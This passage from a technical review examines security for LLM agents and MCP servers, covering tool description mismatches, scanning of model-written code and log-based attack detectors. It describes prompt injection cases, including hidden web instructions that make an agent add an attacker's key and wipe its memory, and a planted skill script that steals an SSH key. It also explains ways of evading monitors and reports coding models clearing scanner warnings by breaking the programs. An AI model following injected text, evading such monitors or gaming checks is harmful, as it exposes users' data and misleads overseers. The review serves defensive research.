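ACaM works from the code because descriptions can be misleading. Santra and colleagues cite two studies that found descriptions diverging from code in 10% to 13% of cases. One is *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2026), by Li, Ma and colleagues. The other, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, taken from an existing collection that covers several MCP marketplaces.

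Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if it does a different job from the one described (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or has an effect that the description leaves out (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim). Φ is the tool's purpose, Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, and the subscripts mark what the description claims and what the code does. Describing an effect that never happens does not make a tool inconsistent.

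Their checker, DCIChecker, first uses static analysis to collect a tool's description, its code and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, the model gets a third prompt that sets out both lines of reasoning and asks for a verdict.

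The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On 400 tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, asking about consistency caught only 47% of the real mismatches, with 96% precision, while asking about inconsistency caught all of them, with 79% precision. The full procedure reached 97% recall and 96% precision. Semgrep and Bandit, which do not compare descriptions with code, flagged 5 and 34 of the 197 real mismatches.

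DCIChecker found 1,907 mismatches, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 with a usable description. At least one turned up in 35% of the servers. The hand check suggests that the true rate is somewhat higher. Of the 400 tools checked, DCIChecker had labelled 200 inconsistent and 200 consistent, and the researchers found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. In the full collection, though, consistent labels outnumber inconsistent ones by about eight to one. If 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 consistent labels are wrong, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches. Adding these and removing the false alarms gives about 2,200 mismatches, or 13% of the tools with a description, and lowers DCIChecker's estimated recall from 97% to about 83%. The 13% and 83% figures are rough because they depend on only five errors.

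Most of these mismatches are a nuisance rather than a danger. In the largest group, 35% of the total, the description promises features the code lacks. In another group, the tool does a different job from the one described, such as a tool described as giving local weather forecasts that looks up exchange rates. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside address, make up 25% of the mismatches and affect about 2.8% of the tools with a description. These resemble the leaking news agent that ACaM was built to catch. A cautious buyer could also use the fact that 183 servers, 8% of the total, contain 60% of the mismatches.

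### From the share flagged to the share exploitable

The share of software that a scanner flags depends on the scanner as well as the software. The share with a real flaw equals the flagged share multiplied by the scanner's precision, which removes false alarms, and divided by its recall, which adds the flaws it missed.

SonarQube flagged 42 of the 583 servers, or 7.2%. If 60% of the flagged servers have a real flaw, it correctly flagged about 25 servers, or 4.3%. If it also finds 30% of all flawed servers, about 84 servers, or 14%, have a flaw. The published 7.2% could therefore be nearly twice the share of servers that SonarQube correctly flagged and half the share that have any flaw.

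A real flaw is not always exploitable. An exposed key may have expired, and a server may run only on its owner's laptop. If an outsider could reach the flaw in a third of the 25 servers, the scan would have found eight exploitable servers, or 1.4%. TaintP2X's scan of repositories had the same problem, since developers confirmed only a few of the paths it reported to them.

A scan of source code cannot show how a server is deployed, because the same code may run behind a company's firewall or in the open. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, instead tested running servers over the internet, using eleven sources to find them. Of the servers audited, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may connect, though some of these may use another kind of login or offer only public information. Padilla also found 687 tools that offered a command shell without access controls.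 The population of servers changes quickly, as 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared three days later.

### Programs written by models

Developers increasingly use models to write application code, and an automatic scan may be the only security check this code gets. To measure how much such a scan reveals, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write Python programs for three sets of tasks, then scanned the programs with Semgrep and Bandit.

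The experiment is useful because the researchers judged security without relying on the scanners. On SecEvalPlus (140 tasks), each program had to pass security tests. On BaxBench (84 small web applications), the researchers attacked the running program. On RiskyPy (73 tasks), a language model judged whether the program contained an exploitable flaw. The table gives the results for DeepSeek's working programs.

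| Benchmark | Share of all programs that were insecure | Share of insecure programs flagged (recall) | Share of flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Across the three models, the scanners flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. Many of the weaknesses there have no recognizable pattern in the code because the flaw is a missing check.

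On RiskyPy, the scanners missed only 6% to 20% of the insecure programs, in large part because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. The scanners also flagged most of the secure programs. The published percentages imply that they flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure programs and about 86% of its secure ones, so a warning gave a developer almost no information about whether a program was secure. On BaxBench, a flagged program was slightly less likely to be exploitable than a program picked at random.

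The result is limited in two ways. Semgrep and Bandit mostly match patterns, and the researchers left out CodeQL, which follows data across functions, because it is too slow to run after every line of code. The verdicts on RiskyPy are also less certain than those on the other two benchmarks. When two experienced engineers independently judged 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 66%, and the judging model agreed with each of them slightly more often than that. A different judge could have noticeably changed the RiskyPy figures, but would not have affected the tests and attacks used on the other two benchmarks.

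### Fixes that break the program

Lunghi and colleagues also gave the models the warnings as the models wrote code. Semgrep ran after each new line. When it raised an alert, the researchers' software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and had the model continue. The prompt instructed the model to follow the recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

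On BaxBench, one warning conflicted with the task. Each application had to accept connections from outside its container, which in Python means listening on 0.0.0.0, but Semgrep has a rule against that. In 79 of 83 cases the models removed the setting anyway, typically by making the server reachable only from its own machine. The program then started normally, but no user could connect to it.

As a result, the share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%. Successful attacks fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attackers could not connect either. But the share of applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%, so a manager who tracked only the number of open warnings would have missed the decline.

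The warnings helped when the fix was a simple substitution and the model was capable. DeepSeek could replace Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one, which made 30 of 99 programs secure and broke 2. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually requires restructuring the program. DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any, while the larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23.

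Across all of RiskyPy, scanner warnings increased DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work without a scanner brought the share to 63.5% but used about ten times as many tokens. Measuring success by scanner results would have shown a far larger gain, because the share of programs that worked and raised no warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%.

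The support assistant could go wrong in the same way. A scanner would be right to flag line 5, but a coding model could clear the warning by replacing the database query with a fixed reply. A team that lets models fix warnings should run the program's ordinary tests after each fix, from outside the machine the program runs on, and drop any rule that forbids something the application needs.

### Seven coding tools compared

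Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, report much higher vulnerability rates. They gave 81 programming tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and counted 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting Python programs. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of the programs had at least one.

These figures are the shares flagged, and no independent test confirmed them. The researchers removed duplicates by hand but did not report precision. CodeQL produced 559 of the reports. It found nothing for six of the twelve flaw types, so the researchers used GPT-4o to look for those, which produced the other 436. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it was used to judge its own results along with those of the other six.

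Some of GPT-4o's reports look doubtful. It reported 51 cases of SQL injection, and in discussing them the researchers mention programs that use parameterised queries, objecting that these programs don't check the input any further. A reviewer who followed OWASP's advice would probably have passed these programs.

Programs that switch on the debug mode of Flask, a Python web framework, account for about a quarter of the total and most of the reports of exposed information. Debug mode can let an outsider run code on the server, so it is dangerous in a published application, but using it is normal on a developer's own machine. CodeWhisperer never switched it on, which helps explain why it had the lowest rate of the seven.

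The tasks also came from a collection written to invite particular flaws. The researchers did not scan human-written solutions to the same tasks, so we cannot tell from the 73% to 90% whether models write less secure code than people do. Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3 may do better. In one example, IBM's watsonx first wrote a seven-line program that passed a web address straight to the system's command line. When the researchers told it to validate and sanitise the input, it wrote 36 lines with proper checks.

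### Open models in place of a scanner

Because pattern-matching scanners miss so much, a company might have a model read its code instead. Running the model on its own computers would keep the code private. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with three openly available models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, on a powerful gaming laptop. A program gave a model one Python file at a time and asked for any security problems. The researchers ran it on three open-source projects, with 224 files and about 100,000 lines in total, and compared the answers with Bandit's.

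The models matched few of Bandit's 41 findings of medium or high severity. Of these, 37 were in Fail2ban, a program that blocks repeated failed logins, and no model matched more than 3% of them. The best recall in the study, 25%, came from matching one of Bandit's four findings in a small habit tracker. The models often invented line numbers for the problems they reported, and they mistook ordinary constants and licence comments for flaws. Each scan took one to four hours, while Bandit took less than a minute.

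The share of false alarms is less certain. The study's text gives a range of 49% to 90%, but its results table shows 14% to 89%, with qwen2.5 having the lowest share on all three projects. The study also treats Bandit's findings as the correct answers, so a flaw that a model found and Bandit missed could not raise the model's recall. The models did report a few plausible flaws of this kind, including a path traversal in the habit tracker that nobody verified. Bandit detected 26% of the known flaws in Agent Audit's benchmark, so agreement with it is a poor measure of how many real flaws a reviewer finds.

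The set-up was also very unfavourable to the models. All three are small enough to run on a laptop and date from 2024 or early 2025. Unlike the agents in Xiong and Zhang's tests, they could not open a second file to see where a value came from. Text inside the code can also mislead a model that reviews it, and Santra and colleagues note that models tend to trust a tool's own description. A company that wants to use a model now would do better to copy DCIChecker, which uses static analysis to gather the relevant functions and then asks the model one narrow question about them.

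## Experiments on detecting attacks in the logs of LLM applications

Unlike a code scan, logs record what an LLM application actually did. In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, detectors that analyzed such logs caught between half and nearly all of the attacks. However, attacks made up a far larger share of the test data than they would of real traffic. At the attack rate assumed earlier for the online shop, one of the best of these detectors would raise more than 300 false alarms for every attack it caught.

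### What a trace has to contain

An investigator needs to know whose permissions each step used and which earlier step led to it, in addition to the inputs, outputs and tool calls that David C suggests recording. Tracing tools store each step as a span, which *A²E* (2026) describes as an operation with a start time, end time, status and some context. All the spans of one run share a trace number, and each span except the first records its parent, the step that led to it.

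Suppose that the attacker's email reaches the version of the support assistant that chooses between `query_orders` and `send_reply`. The trace might look like this, with the times left out:

| Span | Parent | Step | Account | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Agent run | support-agent | Email from customer 20817 | Finished |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | support-agent | Instructions, email | Call to `query_orders` |
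| 3 | 2 | `query_orders` | orders-db | `SELECT name, address FROM customers LIMIT 200` | 200 rows |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | support-agent | Instructions, email, 200 rows | Call to `send_reply` |
| 5 | 4 | `send_reply` | mail | Customer 20817, list of addresses | Sent |

A log that kept only the names of the tools would show `query_orders` followed by `send_reply`, just as it would for a harmless email.

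AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, sort the records of an agent into three kinds:

- Operational records cover the program's own function calls, with a summary of the arguments and the result, the duration and any error.
- Cognitive records cover the exchange with the model, including prompts, answers and whatever reasoning the provider returns.
- Contextual records cover what the agent does to the outside world, such as database queries (with the number of rows), web requests and file access.

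AgentTrace would store the prompts in spans 2 and 4 as cognitive records and the SQL and row count in span 3 as a contextual record. It is a Python package that wraps the agent's functions while the program runs, so developers do not have to rewrite the agent. AlSayyad and colleagues intend it as a basis for security monitoring but report no experiment on detecting attacks.

AgentTrace can export its records to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define field names such as `gen_ai.operation.name` for the kind of operation and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for input length. They represent each agent run, model call and tool call as a span, according to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026). The conventions now also cover workflows and MCP, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), but their official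 status is still "Development". The names may therefore change, and a security rule that uses an old name would then stop matching without producing an error.

Products differ in how much they record without extra setup. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) notes that OpenAI's kit for building agents traces model calls, tool calls and handoffs by default, while Amazon's AgentCore needs a separate package for anything beyond its default records. A trace can also break when one agent passes work to another. In the system presented in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, five agents each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs first. Passing the trace ID along with the request would avoid this, and a web standard for doing so already exists.

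Even in a complete trace, a span's parent shows which step started it but not which piece of text prompted it. The table does not show, for example, that the model called `query_orders` because of the email's last paragraph rather than its first. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not record where a piece of reasoning came from or how old a stored memory is. In its example, an agent reads an outdated memory at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18.

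The logs are too large for people to read in full. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, and that one run of an SQL assistant had 64. At 64 spans per email, 100,000 emails a month would produce 6.4 million spans.

### Signs of particular attacks

The position paper on threat monitoring by Zhang and colleagues lists 14 categories of threat and the records that would reveal each one. The table shows some of them.

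| Attack | What to record | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved documents | Which documents each run used | One document keeps turning up in runs that break the rules |
| Forbidden words disguised with invisible characters | The input before and after clean-up | Large differences, or far more tokens than the length suggests |
| Tampering with the agent's memory | Every write to memory, and who made it | A write from a source with no right to make one |
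| Gradual persuasion over many messages | A safety score for each message | A steady decline |
| Tool-call storm, in which one request sets off many expensive calls | Tool calls and cost per request | Many more calls than usual |
| Documents shown to the wrong user | User, query and document for each search | A document that the user has no permission to read |
| Copying a model through its public interface | The sequence of queries | Long series of queries that differ by a word or two |

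Zhang and colleagues propose these signs without testing them, and some would be common in harmless use. For example, a customer who asks for a comparison of forty products will also trigger many tool calls.

The logs can themselves expose sensitive data. In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent books a flight correctly, but its logging system stores the full payment request, including the card number and security code, in plain text. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the system masks before logging them. But masking also removes evidence. If the shop masked the text of every email, its staff could still see that the agent had read 200 rows, but not the paragraph in the email that made it do so.

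### Rules, baselines and comparison with the task

A fixed rule describes what must not happen, such as the support assistant reading more than five rows. Its alarms are easy to explain, but someone has to think of each danger in advance.

A detector with a learned baseline flags behavior that differs from past runs. For example, if an assistant has only ever read one row from the orders table, the detector raises an alarm when it does anything else. This can catch an attack that nobody foresaw, but it may also flag the first customer who asks about two orders at once.

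The remaining approach compares each step the agent takes with the user's task. If the user asked for a summary of a report, the agent may open the report but has no reason to add a new login key to an account. An unusual request does not trigger an alarm as long as the agent's steps fit it.

Comparing the support assistant's actions with its task does not reveal the attack if the email counts as the task. The attacker wrote the email and asked for 200 addresses in it, so reading those addresses matches the task. The shop would have to define the task itself, for example as telling customers about their own orders. The method suits agents that take instructions from a trusted user and encounter the attack in other material they read while working.

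### TraceAegis: a baseline of normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned baseline on two agents. One reads a patient's description of symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches their checklists. The other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. TraceAegis uses only the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which it collects from a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers, so companies can use it on agents whose prompts and reasoning they cannot see.

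The clinic agent normally looks up the list of valid symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find suitable departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, it may fetch either the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first. TraceAegis avoids treating these two orders as separate patterns by working out from past runs which tools come early and which are interchangeable, and splitting each run into one chain per department.

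A language model then turns each chain into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules, for example into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". For each new run, TraceAegis checks whether each chain has occurred before. If so, the language model checks whether the conditions hold.

The researchers produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs contained a new sequence of calls, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table compares TraceAegis, using the model DeepSeek-V3, with the same model judging the runs alone.

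| Agent | Detector | New sequences found, of 150 | Wrong content found, of 150 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Model alone | 120 | 113 | 94.0% |
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 141 | 148 | 96.7% |
| Purchasing | Model alone | 143 | 84 | 95.0% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 150 | 130 | 93.0% |

The baseline helps most with wrong content, which a model cannot easily recognise without a record of what usually happens. How well it works also depends on the model that checks the conditions. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, TraceAegis found only 64 of the 150 purchasing runs with wrong content.

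These precision figures apply only to a test in which half of the runs are attacks. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent if the test included 300 normal runs, not 1,300, presumably because the other 1,000 were used for the baseline. In that case, TraceAegis raised about 10 false alarms on 300 normal clinic runs (3.3%) and about 21 on 300 normal purchasing runs (7%).

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The company's red team hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before running its checks. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of steps (94%). Liu and colleagues do not give the number of false alarms in this trial.

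All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, which makes normal behaviour easy to learn. The check on conditions is also lenient, because the model is prompted to accept a match if one item is similar and to allow extra items. A call that combines an expected argument with a harmful one might therefore pass.

### AgentTracer: from a known event back to its cause

An alarm does not show how the attacker got in. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from one tool call that staff already know to be wrong and traces it back to the text that caused it.

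In one example, a user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The web page contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows between the steps of its real task. It adds the attacker's login key to the GitHub account, reads the user's received emails, verifies the account and clears its own memory. An auditor notices the cleared memory. The attack's earlier steps pass no data to one another, so a method that follows data from step to step cannot connect them. If the auditor does not find them, the attacker's key stays in the account.

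AgentTracer links the agent's steps using its written reasoning. The agent usually explains each tool call before making it, and a language model extracts from this explanation which document or result prompted the call. The links form a graph in which the nodes are the user's request and whatever the agent read or created, and the arrows are tool calls.

AgentTracer then works out what the request permitted. For example, a request might be to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. A knowledge base adds the steps this task needs, such as finding and opening the file. AgentTracer checks whether the action and target of each tool call fit the request, and whether the call respects the conditions. Sending the whole file to the auditor would break a condition, and sending the summary to someone else would fail the target check.

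Finally, AgentTracer starts from the known event and works backwards through the calls that do not fit. If the trail ends at outside content, such as the web page, it reports an injection and the log line where that content came in.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two public collections. It found the correct point of entry in 94% of cases. On average it recovered 90% of the steps in an attack, and 94% of the steps it reported belonged to the attack. They also used a separate set of 100 attacks to compare it with seven other methods, four of which appear in the table.

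| Method | Correct point of entry | Attack steps recovered | Reported steps that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Codex, reading the logs directly | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran here on DeepSeek-V4-flash, the same small model AgentTracer used. A stronger model might close part of the gap. The researchers also had to rebuild some rival methods from their published descriptions.

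To imitate a long-running system, the AgentTracer experiment mixed the attack logs with five months of normal Codex use, comprising 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. The test is easier than it sounds because the investigator supplies the bad event and AgentTracer searches only the runs that contain a matching call. The worked-out permissions mattered more than the search. On another set of 100 attacks, accuracy in identifying the point of entry fell from 91% to 64% when a model judged directly whether each step fitted the request, without those permissions.

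AgentTracer would be a poor live alarm for attacks. In 100 harmless runs with 394 steps, it marked 38 steps, about one in ten, as not fitting the request. A review found that AgentTracer had marked 13 of these by mistake. In the other 25, the agent had done something the user had not asked for, but no attacker was involved, so all 38 would be false alarms.

AgentTracer also needs the agent's reasoning. When it linked the steps by time alone, its accuracy in identifying the point of entry fell to 74%. This may become a problem, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record.

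### AgentSpy: records from outside the agent

AgentTracer cannot follow an attack into a program that the agent starts, because the agent's log contains only the command that started it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) therefore records the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs its system calls, the requests every program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

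One of their examples is a skill for checking citations in which an attacker has planted a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The two logs look like this (simplified):

```
agent's log:        ran scripts/sync_cache.sh, finished without error

operating system:   curl opened /home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa
                    curl connected to drop.example.net
```

The file is a private login key, and the server belongs to the attacker. The script then runs the citation check that the user expects, so the result also looks normal.

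AgentSpy applies fixed rules to the system calls. It raises an alarm when the agent, or any program that it starts, does one of the following:

- reads passwords, keys or other secrets
- changes or deletes files outside its working folder
- runs programs from untrusted places or gains extra privileges
- connects to a server that is not on the task's list

Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on five attacks from a public collection: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks. It raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

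All four attacks that AgentSpy missed used the backdoor. Its script adds the attacker's server to the Git settings as another destination for the project's code. This change stays inside the permitted folder and makes no network connection, so no rule applies. The harm comes only when the agent later sends code to that server. AgentSpy could catch that connection if it were still running, but a company that used it only to vet a skill before release would have switched it off by then. The researchers suggest an extra rule that flags any new server in a task with no reason to add one.

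The 32 runs produced no false alarms, but they cover only five tasks, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Another part of the same study suggests that broader use would produce false alarms. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In eight of them, the agent had contacted a service irrelevant to the task, such as an unrequested web search. A rule against unlisted servers would flag many such contacts.

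Those repeated runs also show why a learned baseline would be harder to build for a general-purpose agent than for a clinic's triage system. Bühler and colleagues scored how similar three runs of the same task were, based on the commands, files and servers they used, where 1 means the same ones in the same proportions. One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 0.60, while sets that mixed in runs of a very different task averaged 0.30.

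Recording system calls did not noticeably slow the agent, but its running time varied so much between runs that the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can spread the steps of an attack over several conversations with an agent, as the Git backdoor does, so that each one looks harmless. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such attacks. In one of them, someone posing as an engineer asks the agent in six separate sessions to say which data sources it can reach, explain what the configuration files are for, show what one of them contains, summarize it, encode the summary, and send the encoded text to an outside address. Each request could be ordinary work for an agent that helps engineers.

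The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, 14 scenarios of ordinary work, and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Azarafrooz compared three ways of having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the messages. The model judged each session alone, read the full log at once, or read 50 messages that a separate program had selected as surprising.

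Azarafrooz then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword each session that the single-session judge had flagged, until the judge accepted it or six attempts had failed. The web addresses, file names and tool names had to stay the same. The reworded messages typically presented the request as authorised work, such as an approved test.

| What the model read | Attacks found, of 26 | Found after rewording, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on work that resembles an attack, of 14 |
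|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session judge found every attack at the start, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. The rewording targeted only that judge, yet it reduced detection by the full-log reader almost as much. The full-log reader found 5 of the 12 attacks in which the judge no longer flagged any session, but missed 6 others in which the judge still flagged one. The logs fit easily within the model's maximum input, with the largest filling about 15% of it. The harmless messages outweighed the few suspicious ones, and a shop that gives a model its whole log to find slow attacks should expect the same.

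Selecting messages did better on every measure except the original 26 attacks, but the benchmark is too small to show by how much. The gap between 19 and 14 attacks could be chance, and Azarafrooz advises treating all the figures as indications of direction. The scenarios are synthetic, and Claude models did both the attacking and the detecting. All three readers missed five attacks, including one that hid instructions in images.

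Attackers write some of the text in logs, so any model that reviews logs may read text written to mislead it.

### Test conditions and real traffic

The four experiments cover few applications, and attacks are common in all of them.

| Test | Applications | Attacks in the test | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Clinic and purchasing agents, each with a fixed workflow | About half of the runs | About 10 of 300 and 21 of 300 runs |
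| AgentTracer | Agents from two public collections | Every search starts from a known bad event | 13 of 369 legitimate steps |
| AgentSpy | One coding agent on five tasks | 18 of 50 runs | 0 of 32 runs |
| Cross-session benchmark | Seven simulated agents | 26 of 54 scenarios | 3 of 28 for the best reader |

If TraceAegis performed as well on the shop's 100,000 emails a month as it did in the clinic test, it would catch nine or ten of the ten attacks and raise about 3,300 false alarms. For one false alarm per attack, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 3.3% to about 0.01%. Showing that a detector has such a low rate would take about 30,000 normal runs with no false alarms, a hundred times as many as in the largest of these tests.

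A detector with too many false alarms can still be useful when combined with another check. The shop could have a person review only the runs that trigger both the detector and the rule on table names and row counts.

Most of the attacks also followed a script. Only the rewording in Azarafrooz's benchmark responded to a detector, and it nearly halved the number of attacks that the targeted judge caught. Neither the attacks on the clinic agent nor the planted skills took account of how the detectors worked. An attacker who knew AgentSpy's rules could upload a project's confidential files to a server that the task is allowed to use, which would avoid any rule about unlisted servers.

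## Log monitoring in production and in the investigation of incidents

The agents on Salesforce's platform receive about 1.8 million prompts a day, which Salesforce's monitoring reduces to fewer than 30 alerts. The detectors in the experiments would raise far more alerts on the same traffic, but Salesforce has not published how many attacks its system misses. Other companies have had more basic failures. In 2025, two Microsoft products left events out of their audit logs. In 2026, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the police.

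### Salesforce's 30 alerts

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build agents that work with their customer records. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk for security practitioners, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how Salesforce monitors these agents without reading customers' prompts. Detailed notes on the talk's transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, put the scale at 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. The 1.8 million prompts in the title work out to about 150 per agent.

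Salesforce treats prompts as customer data that its security team may not inspect. Its monitoring system therefore tracks what an agent does, including how often it queries the database in a session, what share of the data it reads, how rarely agents access the fields it reads, and whether those fields hold personal information. Fixed rules would not work well because every customer builds its agents differently. A limit of five rows suits a support assistant but would trigger constant alerts for an agent that writes monthly sales reports.

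Instead, the system uses a learned baseline and measures how far each session departs from it, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the value in the new session, *μ* is the average of past sessions and *σ* is their standard deviation. If the support assistant has read 1.1 rows per session on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a session that reads 200 rows scores (200 − 1.1) / 0.5, or about 398. The session would also stand out for reading names and addresses, which the assistant does not normally read.

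The system calculates such deviations for the user, the agent and the organisation, then combines them. A salesperson may have good reason to read far more records than usual at the end of a quarter, so a detector that profiles only people raises many false alarms. Agents have narrower jobs, so their behaviour is more predictable. Salesforce writes in a separate post on log analysis that anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable.

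The team dropped two early ideas. The first was a score for the complexity of database queries, which the team built because it expected thieves to write elaborate ones. But the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how each agent was designed. The second was combining several tables of log data. Using only one table cut the model's retraining time to a third. The remaining method is simple enough for a language model to explain each alert in plain English, and the team accepted some possible loss of accuracy in exchange.

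Attribution was harder to fix. Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the security team could not tell a busy employee from a hijacked agent. Engineers had to add the user's and agent's identities to every record. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the abstract of a later talk, again lists log gaps and attribution among the main difficulties. The talk covers a proof of concept with more than 30 behavioural measures, including the network addresses that agents use and scores from prompt injection filters.

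### False alarms and missed attacks at that volume

A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 1.8 million prompts a day would raise 1,800 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 300 hours, a full day's work for about 38 people. At TraceAegis's 3.3% false-alarm rate in its clinic test, there would be about 59,000 false alarms a day.

Salesforce's system raises fewer than 30 alerts a day, so even if every alert were false, it would wrongly flag less than 0.002% of prompts. This comparison slightly favors Salesforce's system, because it scores sessions, which can contain several prompts. With ten prompts per session, the upper limit would be about 0.017% of sessions, still about 200 times lower than TraceAegis's rate.

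The number of alerts does not show how many attacks the system missed. According to the notes, the team simulates different settings and tunes the detector towards the alert volume it wants. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts even if the attacks continue. If 20 of the 30 alerts were real, recall would be 80% on a day with 25 attacks and 1% on a day with 2,000, but the published figure would be the same on both days.

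Its precision is also unknown. At the time of the talk, Salesforce's staff were still marking past alerts as right or wrong. They were also planning to have a red team attack agents in a controlled environment, which could provide an estimate of recall. Salesforce intends to let the system stop sessions automatically only after that exercise.

Some attacks would be hard for any such system to detect. An attacker who emails the support assistant once a day, each time asking for one other customer's order, makes it read only one row from the usual table. Each session updates the baseline, so an attacker who slowly increases the volume may cause the system to treat large queries as normal. The team also expects about 14 days of noisy alerts before a new agent's baseline settles, which is only about 2,100 prompts at 150 a day.

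The alerts also arrive late. The version that Rittinghouse and Huang presented ran in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to detect an anomaly, while the attack on the support assistant took four seconds. An alert the next morning could stop the attacker from fetching another 200 addresses, but the attacker would already have the first 200. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they are running.

### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

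Salesforce's method depends on a complete log. In 2025, it emerged that the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's documents, could be incomplete. When an employee has Copilot summarise a file, the log normally records that Copilot opened it for that employee. In some cases, Copilot returned the summary but the log did not show the file.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed while testing a product feature that relies on the audit log that the records he expected did not always appear. He reported the gap to Microsoft, which finished its fix on 17 August. He describes the incident in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

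The logging gap was at least a year old. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. Anyone who saw that talk could have read files without leaving the usual record. The gap could also occur by accident, so a missing record does not prove that someone was hiding something.

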